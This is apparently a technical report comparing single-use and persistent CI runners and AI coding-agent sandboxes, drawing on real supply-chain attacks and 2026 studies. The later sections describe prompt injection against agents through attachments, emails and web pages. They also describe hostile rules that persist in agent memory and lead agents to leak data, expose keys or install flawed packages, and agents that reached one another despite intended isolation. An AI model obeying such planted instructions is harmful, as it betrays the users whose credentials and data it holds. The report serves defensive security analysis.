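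The malicious code first read the runner software's environment variables. On a GitHub-hosted Linux runner, it then searched the memory of the program running the job for the secrets GitHub had passed to that job. On a self-hosted runner, it instead searched the disk for a wide range of data an attacker could use or sell, including keys for logging in to other computers, cloud and database credentials, Kubernetes and Docker logins, cryptocurrency wallets, and users' command histories.

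The attackers evidently expected a self-hosted machine to hold valuable credentials unrelated to the current job. Its maintainers may log in to other systems from it, and earlier jobs may leave login data behind, as the Guardian's failed release job did. A GitHub-hosted machine has no such history. This is good evidence that clean machines reduce what an attacker can steal in a single intrusion, in addition to ending the intrusion sooner.

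However, the code distinguished between GitHub's machines and everyone else's, not between single-use and persistent ones. If an owner builds a cloud key into an image, every single-use machine made from that image will have the key on its disk. The same search would find very little to steal on a persistent runner that holds only public source code. An owner who switches to single-use runners therefore also has to check what the image contains. CrowdStrike analysed what the code was written to steal but didn't count what the attackers obtained, so the size of the difference in practice is unknown.

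Fresh machines also did not protect the secrets of the jobs that used the action. In the earlier example, ten of the 40 daily jobs have a token with write access. If all 40 used a tampered action, the attackers could collect ten write tokens a day from 40 clean machines, as many as they could collect from one persistent runner.

The attackers also altered version 0.69.4 of the Trivy scanner itself. According to CrowdStrike, that version left behind a program that waited five minutes and then contacted the attackers' server about every 50 minutes, ready to download and run other programs. It could make contact only once on a machine that exists for 20 minutes, but it might have continued for days on a persistent runner whose clean-up didn't stop it. Single use would have shortened this part of the attack, but the altered scanner also stole credentials.

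### Two attacks on the same day

On 18 May 2026, attackers used the same method on issues-helper and maintain-one-comment, two actions from a group called actions-cool. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that they pointed every tag of both actions to new code, which read the job's credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside server. Workflows that named an exact commit instead of a tag were unaffected. Kurmi, who works for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for runners, doesn't say how many projects lost credentials.

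A much broader campaign, Megalodon, took place on the same day. The attackers changed projects' own workflows instead of an action that the projects used. The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company SafeDep, reports 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories within six hours. The attackers used throwaway accounts and made the commits look like routine automation by giving them author names such as "build-bot". The planted workflows stole CI secrets, cloud credentials, login keys, and the tokens that jobs use to request temporary cloud credentials. They also searched the source code for secrets.

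StepSecurity says the campaign targeted repositories with weak branch protection, the rules about who can change important branches and how. A total of 5,561 repositories received a malicious workflow, but the number of thefts is lower if some of those workflows never ran or found no secrets. CPO Magazine's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Infects Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories* reports that nine infected packages from one affected project, Tiledesk, also reached its users.

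The Shai-Hulud worm also suggests that criminals see little need to stay on runners. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analysed what appeared to be the worm's source code, published on GitHub on 12 May. The program keeps itself running in the background on machines outside CI systems, but on a runner it collects credentials and uses them to spread. This is only one group's software, but it fits the lack of public cases in which criminals waited on a reused runner for later jobs.

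### What the next machine downloads

Megalodon's planted workflows could steal secrets from every later run, even if each run got a new machine. The malicious workflow was in the repository, so GitHub would start it again without the attackers having persistence on any runner.

The Shai-Hulud program also uses the repository this way. It can add files to a project's branches that run when a developer opens the project in a common code editor or starts an AI coding assistant there. The commits have a routine message about updating dependencies. Even if a company destroys every runner promptly, a developer's laptop can still be infected when they download the latest code and open the project.

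Attackers can also use shared caches, which GitHub stores separately from the runner, so they outlast it much as an attached cache disk does. Houwing credits Khan with showing in 2024 that a job with a read-only token and no secrets could still poison a cache and use it to attack a release workflow. So in principle, a stranger who opens a pull request from a fork could use even the nearly empty machine it runs on in an attack.

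This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. *TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026) says the attack began with an ordinary-looking pull request that nobody had to merge. A workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger ran the attacker's code, which saved tampered files in the cache. Hours later, the release job restored those files, which took the job's temporary publishing credential from memory, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

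The attack didn't require the two jobs to share a machine. Rapid7 notes that the attacker didn't alter the publishing workflow, so a reviewer reading it would have found nothing wrong. The packages also had valid provenance, since they came from the project's real release job. SLSA's level 3 forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and that rule would have mattered more here than the requirement for a fresh machine. trackr.live adds that GitHub's audit log doesn't record writes to the cache, which makes such an attack hard to trace.

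Jobs can also leave credentials in artifacts, the files that a job saves for people or other jobs to download, such as a finished program or a test report. Houwing mentions that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found tokens in artifacts from projects owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. An artifact remains on GitHub after the machine is gone, and anyone who can download it can use any token in it that still works.

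### Stolen credentials that start new jobs

A stolen credential that works for months weakens the case for single-use runners most, because the thief can use it to start new jobs. The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026) describes a campaign that Wiz has followed since 15 September. The attackers start with tokens stolen from developers and automation accounts. In each repository a token can reach, their software adds a branch with a new workflow. The workflow writes the job's secrets to its log, altered so that GitHub's masking misses them. The software then downloads the log and deletes the run.

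Wiz recovered more than 13,500 of these branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The campaign was still running on 24 October. Khan and Stawinski used much the same approach to get the secrets of PyTorch's bots on GitHub-hosted runners, but Gheist's operators already have the tokens and don't need a persistent runner to get them.

Two common precautions fail against Gheist. Limiting job tokens makes no difference, because the planted workflow gives its own job token no permissions and can still read the stored secrets. Blocking connections to unknown servers doesn't help either, because the secrets leave through GitHub. After such an attack, the owner has to revoke the stolen token and replace every secret that the repository could read, not just delete the branch.

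### Which harms remain

The table assumes that the owner really does supply a clean machine for every job.

| Harm | Effect of single use | Control for what remains |
|---|---|---|
| A leftover process takes tokens from later jobs | Prevents it | None, while the image stays clean |
| Malicious code finds logins that earlier jobs left | Prevents it | Keep keys out of the image |
| An intruder explores the company's network | Shortens it to one job | Limits on network traffic |
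| An intruder uses a job token to change the repository | Shortens it to one job | Narrow tokens |
| A tampered action copies a job's secrets | No effect | Pinned dependencies and limits on outgoing traffic |
| A poisoned cache alters a release | No effect | Separate release jobs without a shared cache |
| A planted workflow collects secrets on every run | No effect | Branch protection and secrets limited to particular workflows |
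| A thief keeps using a long-lived key | No effect | Temporary credentials, or a new key |

Pinning a dependency means choosing one exact version, which for an action is identified by a full commit hash. Pinning a clean commit would have protected projects from the moved tags in both the Trivy and issues-helper attacks. But an action may download other software when it runs. trivy-action downloads the Trivy scanner, so a project that had pinned a clean copy of the action could still have received the altered scanner if its settings called for that version.

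The malicious code in the Trivy attack mainly sent stolen data to a web address that resembled Aqua Security's own, and limits on outgoing traffic would have blocked that route. If the transfer failed and the action had a suitable GitHub token, the code created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the encrypted data there. An owner therefore needs tokens with narrow permissions as well as a list of permitted addresses.

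Splitting work into separate jobs is probably the best complement to single-use machines. A security scanner usually needs to read the code but doesn't need the key for publishing a release. If the scan and the release are steps in one job, a tampered scanner can steal that key. Running them as separate jobs, each on its own fresh machine, limits the scanner to its own job's credentials, which might be a single read-only token. This separation is weaker on a persistent runner, because the scanner could leave a process behind to wait for the release job.

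The separation has to cover everything that passes between jobs. TanStack's publishing credential was available only to its release workflow, but the attacker reached it through the cache. PyTorch doesn't allow release builds to use the shared cache, a rule that would block that route but make builds slower. A project with infrequent releases may find the slowdown easy to accept.

### What GitHub changed in 2026

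In March, GitHub (2026) published a plan, with target dates, to address most of these remaining harms. GitHub acknowledged that exact commits are hard to manage across many workflows, and that projects often can't see which other actions their own actions use. It therefore planned to lock all of these actions, and aimed for general release in six months.

Lockfiles took about seven months to arrive, and GitHub (2026) released them on 28 October for all the main plans on its website. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions used by other actions. Developers can keep readable tags in their workflows, and GitHub will run the recorded commits even if someone moves a tag. Administrators can require lockfiles, but otherwise owners adopt them one workflow at a time. When the preview began, GitHub (2026) cautioned that locking a dependency doesn't determine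 whether it is safe, so a project that locks a malicious commit will keep running it.

Pinning also delays fixes. GitHub changed its standard action for downloading code in June and extended the change to older versions in July. According to Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, workflows that pinned one exact version got the change only if their owners updated the pin.

About six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for some jobs that outsiders can start (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This closes the route that the TanStack attacker used. Scheduled jobs and jobs that run after someone changes the main branch can still write to the cache, so a tampered dependency in one of those jobs might still poison it.

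Other changes limit who can start a job. Since June, owners have been able to let contributors change code without letting them run workflows, though by default everyone with write access can still do both (GitHub, 2026). This restriction could have stopped Gheist where the stolen token belonged to someone without permission to run workflows. GitHub postponed its default block on `pull_request_target` from 2 November to 2 December.

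The automatic hold on suspicious runs, which GitHub introduced on 28 July, seems to have worked well against Gheist in public repositories, where every run that Wiz checked was still waiting for approval. But the hold doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, and Gheist succeeded in both. Even in public repositories, it stops only runs that GitHub recognises as suspicious. A new version of GhostAction, a separate campaign, ran in public repositories until GitHub began to block it on 9 October.

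Progress on controlling outgoing traffic was slower. GitHub's plan includes a firewall for its own runners that would run outside the virtual machine, so a job with full control of the machine couldn't turn it off. In July, GitHub said a technical preview could record traffic and that blocking would come later. A record might help an owner work out which secrets to replace, but it wouldn't prevent the theft.

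In October, GitHub (2026) also began a public preview of a package firewall for Enterprise Cloud customers. It checks the packages that runners and AI coding agents download, and can hold back new versions for a period the administrator chooses. Owners have to configure their machines to use it. A smaller change that applies much more widely came in July, when GitHub's tool for updating dependencies began waiting three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. The delay gives researchers time to find malicious releases, but it doesn't affect a job that downloads the newest version directly.

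GitHub also made it harder to turn a publishing credential stolen from a job into a malicious release. It owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and in May it introduced an option that holds a new version there until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. The option might have stopped the TanStack releases if the project had used it and the maintainers had noticed that they hadn't planned them.

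In its March plan, GitHub also promised to tie secrets to particular workflows and branches, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive them. It aimed to release this within six months, but its July list of completed changes didn't include it. On 26 October, The Hacker News reported, citing GitHub's documentation, that anyone with write access to a repository could still read every secret configured there. Many of the protections GitHub did release are optional for existing organisations, as Houwing points out, so an older project may have few of them unless someone has turned them on.

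## The dispute over keeping or discarding an AI agent's sandbox

Companies that sell AI coding agents, which are programs that use an AI model to write and change software, face much the same choice as the owner of a CI runner. They can destroy an agent's sandbox after a task or keep it for the next one. In January 2026, the cloud company Fly.io declared temporary sandboxes obsolete. The best-known agents still start each task on a new machine, but nearly all of them save something to make the next start faster.

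### What an agent does in its sandbox

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the function that misreads dates. The sandbox holds a copy of the repository and the tools to build it. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the guide to the company's coding agent, describes the work as a loop. The program calls the model, carries out the actions in the reply, such as reading a file or running a command, and repeats this until the task is complete or the developer cancels it. The agent might write a test that fails, install a missing package, change the function, and run the tests until they pass. It then usually opens a pull request.

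An agent installs the same packages and runs the same tests as a CI job would, so a poisoned package can get into its sandbox the same way. An attacker can also hide instructions in text that the agent reads. The code editor Cursor has cloud agents that run commands without asking for approval, and Cursor's *Security overview* warns that such instructions might make an agent send code to an outside server.

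An agent's task also has a less definite end than a CI job. The developer may read the pull request the next day, ask for a change, and want the agent to continue from where it stopped. A company that destroys the sandbox after each task therefore has to decide when a task is over.

### Fly.io's case for keeping the machine

Kurt Mackey, Fly.io's founder, argued in *Code And Let Live* that an agent needs a computer, meaning a machine with durable storage that doesn't necessarily vanish after one job.

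Much of Mackey's complaint is about rebuilding. An agent in a new sandbox has to reinstall the project's packages for every pull request. Human developers don't create a new development environment for each feature, and he saw no reason why agents should. He wrote that the industry was spending tens of millions of dollars on ways to save and restore temporary sandboxes, and that it could avoid the problem by keeping the machine.

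Temporary sandboxes also have nowhere to keep data. Developers who want an agent to work with realistic data set up databases or cloud storage outside the sandbox, and agents carry information from one session to the next in "plan files". On a durable machine, the agent could write a file and find it there later.

Time limits are another problem, though Mackey thought about 99% of agent runs in sandboxes need less than 15 minutes. As an exception, he described having an agent build a documentation site by writing and testing examples one at a time, which took much longer.

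Mackey also wanted agents to work beside programs that stay running. Phoenix.new, an agent that builds web applications, runs on the same machine as the application it has written, so when a user hits an error, the agent can see it in the log and start fixing it. Mackey had kept a program for managing his children's devices on one machine for a month and saw no reason ever to stop. He expected many people to own small programs like this, which an agent would change on the machine where they run. He admitted that most of his own team didn't share this expectation.

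Mackey's post also introduced Fly.io's new machines for agents, and he was open about trying to sell them. His examples come from his own work, and he doesn't measure how much time agents lose by rebuilding. Cloudflare, which sells a competing product, published a measurement in April 2026. Starting a sandbox, downloading the JavaScript library axios and installing its packages took 30 seconds, while restoring a saved copy took two seconds. At 40 tasks a day, restoring would save about 19 minutes of machine time. On a 15-minute task, the extra 28 seconds would add only about 3%. A large project would take much longer to prepare, but the comparison shows that an agent can avoid most of the rebuilding on a new machine if the company saves a prepared copy.

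### How Sprites work

Fly.io's Sprites are Linux virtual machines that the user fully controls and that last until the user deletes them. *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* explains how Fly.io creates one in a second or two. The company's older machines can take more than a minute to create, mostly because Fly.io has to download and unpack the customer's own container image for each one. Every Sprite starts from the same standard container, so Fly.io can keep a pool of empty Sprites ready.

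Each Sprite has a 100 GB disk. The lasting copy of its data is in object storage, a cloud service that holds the data in separate pieces. The fast disk on the physical server is only a cache. A small map records which pieces make up the disk. Saving or restoring a checkpoint changes only the map, so both are quick. Mackey reported a restore of about one second. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, gives about 300 milliseconds for saving a checkpoint. Willison discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work.

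A Fly.io Sprite goes to sleep after 30 seconds without activity and costs very little until it wakes. Fly.io estimates that a busy four-hour coding session costs about 46 cents. At these prices, an owner has little financial reason to delete an idle machine and might keep dozens for months. Fly.io installs several companies' agents on each Sprite and sets Claude, Anthropic's model, to run without asking for permission. This setting suits a machine the owner can easily restore, but it may make an intrusion more likely.

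In July 2026, Mackey restated the argument in *Turn And Face The Strange*: "robots don't want sandboxes. They want computers." Fly.io had raised more money and would now concentrate on Sprites, and Mackey was handing the chief executive role to Scott Johnston, who used to run Docker. The company also added a way to copy one prepared Sprite many times, and a service that lets agents use other systems without holding a credential that would be useful if stolen.

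Customers had asked for these features most. Mackey wrote that so many agent companies still used Fly.io's older machines because the product it had launched specifically for them months earlier lacked these features. Temporary sandboxes were evidently not obsolete even among Fly.io's own customers. The copying feature also makes it easy to give each task its own copy of a clean machine and delete it afterwards, the practice the January post argued against.

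### Tasks that last for days

OpenAI offers some support for keeping machines. On 11 June 2026, it announced plans to buy Ona, whose cloud sandboxes stay online when developers turn off their own computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026). OpenAI said that the most valuable work of its agent, Codex, was taking hours or days instead of minutes, and that Ona provides "secure, persistent environments" for it. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) made a similar point about agents that run for days and need to save intermediate results.

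But a "persistent" sandbox can mean one that lasts throughout a long task or one that an agent reuses for unrelated tasks. OpenAI's reasons support only the first meaning. In October 2026, OpenAI described the Agents API's sandboxes as giving each session its own workspace, where files stay while the session continues. OpenAI may delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals. Developers can save a template for later sessions, but it records only the configuration, not the contents of a running workspace.

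Mackey wants a sandbox to last through a task and carry over to the next one. He describes finishing one pull request and starting the next on the same machine without a restart, which is how a persistent runner works. His examples of long tasks and stored data are good reasons to keep a sandbox until the work is finished, but weaker reasons to reuse it for the next task. A program that people use every day, like the one for his children's devices, does need a lasting machine, but its owner could run it on a separate machine and still give the agent a new sandbox for each change.

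### Agents that start each task on a new machine

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, is the closest to CI because it runs on GitHub Actions. *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (GitHub, 2026) says that the agent starts a new environment for each task, by default on a standard GitHub-hosted runner. Since 2025, companies have also been able to run the agent on their own machines, for example to give it access to internal packages (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners*, 2025).

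For companies that host their own runners, GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* recommends only single-use runners. This is broader than GitHub's advice for ordinary CI, which is to use them for autoscaling. These companies must also turn off Copilot's built-in firewall, which doesn't work on self-hosted runners, and restrict network access themselves. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to choose one type of runner for the agent and stop repositories from changing it.

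OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor also give each new task or agent its own machine or container. OpenAI does this in the cloud version of Codex, which prepares the container before the agent starts work. Anthropic does it in Claude Code's cloud sessions, formerly called "Claude Code on the web", and Google does it for its agent, Jules. Mistral AI does the same for its coding agent and, according to its *Sandbox environment*, deletes the sandbox when the session ends.

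The table compares these products with Sprites. The months show when the companies' documents contained each detail, not when the feature began. Two details about Codex, how long its cache lasts and who shares it, come from *Codex CLI in Docker* (Vaughan, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's documentation.

| Product | How long the sandbox lives | What the company saves | What tasks or users share | Credentials in the sandbox |
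|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | One task (April 2026) | Downloaded packages, if the owner sets up a cache (April 2026) | No environment, unless the owner reuses self-hosted runners (April 2026) | Copilot's own token and any secrets the owner gives it (April 2026) |
| OpenAI Codex cloud | One container for each agent (May 2025) | Prepared container, for 12 hours (March 2026) | Users of an environment share the saved container on business plans (March 2026) | Environment variables throughout, secrets only during set-up (March 2026) |
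| Claude Code cloud sessions | One session, until it has been inactive for a time (November 2026) | Disk after set-up, for about seven days (July 2026), and the conversation (November 2026) | Sessions in an environment start from the same saved disk (July 2026) | Environment variables (July 2026), but not the user's GitHub login (November 2026) |
| Google Jules | One task (July 2026) | Disk after set-up (July 2026) | Later tasks on the repository start from the same saved disk (July 2026) | Any secrets in the repository, which Google warns users not to put there (July 2026) |
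| Cursor cloud agents | One agent, until it has been idle for a time (September 2026) | Disk, until nobody has used it for 90 days, and the conversation (September 2026) | Agents in an environment start from the same prepared disk (October 2026) | Environment variables, including secrets hidden from the model (September 2026) |
| Fly.io Sprites | Until the user deletes it (January 2026) | Whole disk and its checkpoints (January 2026) | Any tasks the user runs on it (January 2026) | Whatever the user puts there (January 2026) |

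Cursor comes closest to keeping the machine. When an agent has been idle for a time, Cursor hibernates its virtual machine and later deletes it, but keeps a copy of the disk so the agent can resume without downloading the repository again. Each time an agent starts or resumes from the copy, Cursor extends its retention by 90 days. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* notes that users can't delete these copies on demand.

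Claude Code loses more when a session ends. If a user reopens a session after Anthropic has reclaimed its virtual machine, Anthropic supplies a new machine and restores the conversation. According to Anthropic, commands that were still running and tasks scheduled within the session stop for good. A user who wants a web server to stay up for a month therefore has to host it elsewhere, as Mackey complained.

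Long-lived agents can also weaken the protection of temporary credentials. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes giving an agent one-hour credentials for a customer's AWS account. When the agent wakes, Cursor replaces any that have expired or have less than 15 minutes left. An intruder still in the sandbox could take each new set, as Khan took a later job's token at GitHub.

### Claude Code on a company's own machines

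Companies can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines. Anthropic calls the program that does this a runner and compares it to a self-hosted CI runner. The runner takes sessions from one owner at a time, usually the user who started the first one. By default it exits when its active sessions finish, so that the company can restart it with an empty disk.

In its November 2026 security advice, Anthropic tells companies to give each session a fresh container or virtual machine and to destroy it afterwards. It notes that the runner doesn't stop background processes from earlier commands when a session ends, so destroying the machine is what stops them. It also tells companies not to reuse a disk between restarts, except to keep a prepared copy of the repository, and never to reuse one for a different owner.

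Anthropic's August announcement of the feature, *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, was less strict. It described runners as long-lived processes that may serve several sessions, and said that giving each session its own copy of the code keeps the work isolated. Separate copies stop sessions from accidentally overwriting each other's files, but they are a much weaker barrier against hostile code, which may be able to read files elsewhere on the machine.

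Two of the example configurations that accompany the November advice let a runner take four sessions at once, although the default is one. A company that copied them without changing this setting would get weaker isolation than Anthropic recommends. All four sessions would normally belong to one user, but Claude Tag lets people start sessions from the messaging service Slack. The agent itself owns the sessions in Slack channels, so work started by different people can share a machine.

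OpenAI gives similar but looser advice to developers who supply their own sandboxes. It tells them to separate sandboxes by user or by workload, because agents that share one can reach the same files and credentials. A developer could follow that advice and still keep one machine for all of a user's tasks.

### What a saved set-up carries into new machines

Codex, Claude Code and Jules avoid most of the rebuilding by saving a container or disk after set-up. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that a set-up script runs the first time someone starts a session in an environment. Anthropic then saves the disk, and later sessions start from that copy. The copy includes installed packages and other files but no running processes.

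Anthropic saves the disk before the agent starts work. If the agent installs a malicious package during a session, the package doesn't reach the next session, though it would on a persistent runner. Google's *Environment setup* describes Jules as also saving the disk before the agent starts. Both agents can therefore start quickly without passing one task's changes to the next, which addresses much of Mackey's complaint about rebuilding.

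The remaining danger is a package that is already malicious when the set-up script installs it. Every new machine started from the saved disk then contains that package. Suppose a team starts 40 tasks a day, evenly spread, all in one environment. A saved disk that lasts seven days could expose 280 tasks to the package, and one that lasts 12 hours could expose 20. Reinstalling everything for each task would expose only the tasks that started before the registry removed the package. But a saved disk made before the attack can also protect a team, because it doesn't contain the malicious version.

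How soon the package disappears depends on the product. Anthropic runs the script again after about seven days, or sooner if someone changes the script or the permitted network addresses. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environments*, writes that changing the scripts, environment variables or secrets also discards Codex's saved container, and that Codex can run a maintenance script each time it restores the container. A team might use that script to update packages, which could replace a malicious version or install a new malicious one. Cursor's 90-day limit may never apply to a disk in daily use, so the team would have to request a new disk or wait for Cursor to prepare one. Even then, Cursor may run the install script on a disk it prepared earlier.

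A saved disk can hold credentials too. Cursor warns that if a developer saves a disk containing local settings files, the secrets in them may be available to later agents. OpenAI says it removes set-up secrets before the Codex agent starts, but if a set-up script writes a secret to an ordinary file, it might remain in the saved container. On business plans, other people's agents could then read it.

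Copilot instead runs its set-up steps again for every task. GitHub's example speeds them up with the Actions cache, the service that the TanStack attacker poisoned.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Checkpoints look like a compromise between keeping and discarding a sandbox. The agent keeps its machine, and the owner restores it to a saved state if something goes wrong. As with CI machines, this is safer if a job can't tamper with the software that restores the machine. The owner also has to choose the right checkpoint.

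Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint every hour, on the hour. At 10:05 it installs a malicious package that leaves a program on the disk, and the owner notices at 16:05. The six checkpoints from 11:00 to 16:00 all contain the program, so restoring any of them brings it back. Restoring the 10:00 checkpoint removes it, but the owner loses six hours of work and still has to replace any credentials the program copied. The agent might then install the same package again.

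The owner also has to know when the intrusion began. Willison notes that a Sprite keeps its five latest checkpoints where programs on the machine can read their files directly. In this example, all five would contain the intruder's program. That program is designed not to disturb anything, so an owner who chose the newest checkpoint that seemed to work would probably choose one of the five. The Claude agent that comes with a Sprite saves checkpoints often and without asking. Frequent checkpoints help with accidents such as a deleted directory, which people notice quickly, but an intruder can stay hidden until every recent checkpoint is compromised.

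An owner can avoid having to work out when an intrusion happened by saving one checkpoint before the agent runs any untrusted code and restoring it after every task. Willison describes this use of Sprites. It should be nearly as safe as a new machine for each task, provided the checkpoint was clean and the restoration works. But it erases everything the agent stored on the disk, which is what Mackey wanted to keep, so the owner has to store elsewhere whatever the next task needs. This is simple for code, because the agent can put its changes in a pull request for someone to review. A large test database is harder to check, and an intruder could hide something in it.

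Sprites have a further weakness against a capable intruder. Fly.io runs the software that saves and restores the disk in the same virtual machine as the user's code, and a container separates the two. A restore can restart that container without restarting the virtual machine, so an intruder who had broken out of the container might survive the restore or interfere with it. Deleting the Sprite and creating a new one would be safer and takes only a second or two.

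The effects of restoring a sandbox also depend on what its checkpoint contains. Cloudflare offers sandboxes that sleep when idle, and in April 2026 it was about to add automatic disk copies so that a sandbox could wake with its files in place. It planned to save memory later, so that running programs could continue where they stopped. Restoring memory would also bring back an intruder's running process, which a disk copy alone doesn't preserve.

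## How far the evidence from runners applies to agents

The break-ins at GitHub and PyTorch worked because a machine ran a stranger's code in a job with weak credentials and later ran jobs with stronger credentials. An agent's sandbox can be vulnerable in the same way if its owner reuses it. But agents differ from CI jobs, most importantly because many have memory that remains after the owner destroys the sandbox.

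### Matching the parts

| CI runner | AI agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Task | A job follows the steps in a workflow file, while an agent chooses its steps as it works |
| Runner | Sandbox | An agent may use several sandboxes in one task, or none |
| Job token | Agent's credential, such as access to a repository, mailbox or cloud account | A job token expires with the job, but an agent's credential may last for months |
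| Later job | Later task | The same person often starts both tasks and gives them the same access |
| Build cache | Agent's memory and saved instruction files | A cache holds files for a job to use, while a memory holds text that can change what the agent decides to do |

An agent's memory is a set of notes about its user or project that the agent or a separate program writes in one session and loads in another. Instruction files are text files that do a similar job, and developers use them for coding rules and preferences. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex reads one named AGENTS.md.

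Memory is the loosest match in the table and probably the most important. Like the tampered files in TanStack's cache, a malicious instruction in an agent's memory can reach a new machine, but it doesn't have to contain any code. The agent may carry it out using its own credentials. Memory is also harder to check than a cached package, because it has no published version for its owner to compare it with.

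METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a shared package repository in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them in separate sandboxes. Isolation therefore depends on more than how long each sandbox lasts.

### When a reused sandbox is like a reused runner

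The comparison is strongest when an agent handles something untrusted in one task and gets stronger credentials, or another person's data, in the next. Suppose a company keeps one sandbox for an agent that answers customers in the morning and fixes code in the afternoon. A customer sends an attachment that leaves a program running in the sandbox. When the agent receives a write token for the afternoon's work, the program can take it, as Khan did at GitHub.

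If several people use the sandbox, the program can also read whatever files they leave there. This may be a bigger problem than in CI, because an agent that works with email, calendars and invoices probably leaves more private data on the disk than a build does.

A single attempt to break in is less likely to succeed against an agent than against a runner. A runner executes a stranger's code once the project starts a job for their fork pull request. Hostile text works only if the agent obeys it, which it usually doesn't. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes automated attacks on agents, includes 30 cases of hostile instructions in material such as emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 16.7% of cases against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 23.3% against Codex.

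But an attacker can easily send many messages. If each had an independent 16.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 84%. On a reused sandbox, one success may be enough to reach every later task. If the owner destroys the sandbox after each task, the attacker has to succeed during a task that has something worth stealing.

### One user, long tasks and unclear endings

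A developer who works alone may give an agent the same GitHub login and the same repository in every task. The first task then has the same access as later ones, so an intruder gains little by waiting. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, an intruder on a persistent runner waited for four jobs on average before one arrived with a write token.

Destroying the sandbox still shortens the intrusion and helps protect any new data that later tasks bring, but it can't protect a long-lived key that the intruder copied during the first task. The PyTorch break-in is poor evidence about this case because the first job there had almost nothing worth stealing.

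Long tasks also weaken the comparison. If an agent works on one task for five days, even a single-use sandbox gives an intruder as much time as Khan had on GitHub's runner. Fly.io's argument for keeping machines is also strongest for such tasks.

However, an agent doesn't have to use one machine throughout a long task. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic changed its hosted service for agents. In the first version, one container held the sandbox, the program that calls the model, and the record of the session. If the container failed, the user lost the session. Anthropic then moved the program and the record out of the container. The program now requests a container only when the agent needs one, and can start another and continue from the record if that container fails. The median wait for the model's first response fell by about 60%, because the model could start without waiting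 for a container.

Anthropic presents this partly as a way to survive failures, but an owner could use the same design to replace a working sandbox every few hours. Doing so would stop a leftover process before the task ended. It would not remove hostile text from the session's record, and the agent's unfinished files would still have to move to the new sandbox.

Because an agent's task may have no clear end, an owner could instead replace the sandbox whenever the level of trust changes, for example before the agent gets a stronger credential or starts work for another person. A developer could then keep one sandbox through several days of comments on the same pull request. This rule would be harder to apply to agents than to CI jobs, because a CI workflow specifies which secrets each job receives, while an agent may need new access halfway through a task.

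### Instructions that persist through memory

Several research groups tested in 2026 whether hostile text from one session could affect an agent in another. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, each with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. They made 360 text, image and PDF samples by adding hostile rules, worded as the user's own requests, to ordinary question-and-answer material. An agent first answered a question about a sample. The user then made a routine request in a new session, such as asking for a calendar entry when the stored rule was to invite an outsider.

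On average, OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and obeyed it in 55.5% of the later-session trials. Claude Code stored it in 66.9% and obeyed it in 81.7%. Because Claude Code obeyed the rule more often than it stored it, the later-session trials apparently began with the rule already in memory. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough success rate for the whole attack of 41% on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code.

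An attack that does nothing at first can still work later. Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked data in the first session in 6.4% of trials, and in 70% of later-session trials. A warning in the agent's instructions often made the agent less likely to store a rule, but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

Huang and colleagues ran the agents in local environments that the user controls. Destroying such an environment would have stopped the later leaks only if doing so also deleted the agent's memory. A user who saved the memory so that the agent could keep learning would have saved the hostile rule too.

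Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, started with hostile text already in a fictional software engineer's workspace files. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The text told the agent to write code that exposed a private login key, install a package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. The table shows each attack's success rate in ten single-session trials and how often the text was still there after a sequence of three sessions.

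| Model | Expose a private key | Install a flawed package | Recommend a credit card | Text still there after three sessions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

Each combination had only ten trials, so small differences mean little. The more useful result is that a model can refuse an instruction without removing it. Opus never exposed the key, but it left the instruction in place in every three-session test. When it recognised the credit card rule as hostile, it usually ignored the rule and suggested that the user delete it. If the user did nothing and later switched to a weaker model, that model might follow the rule.

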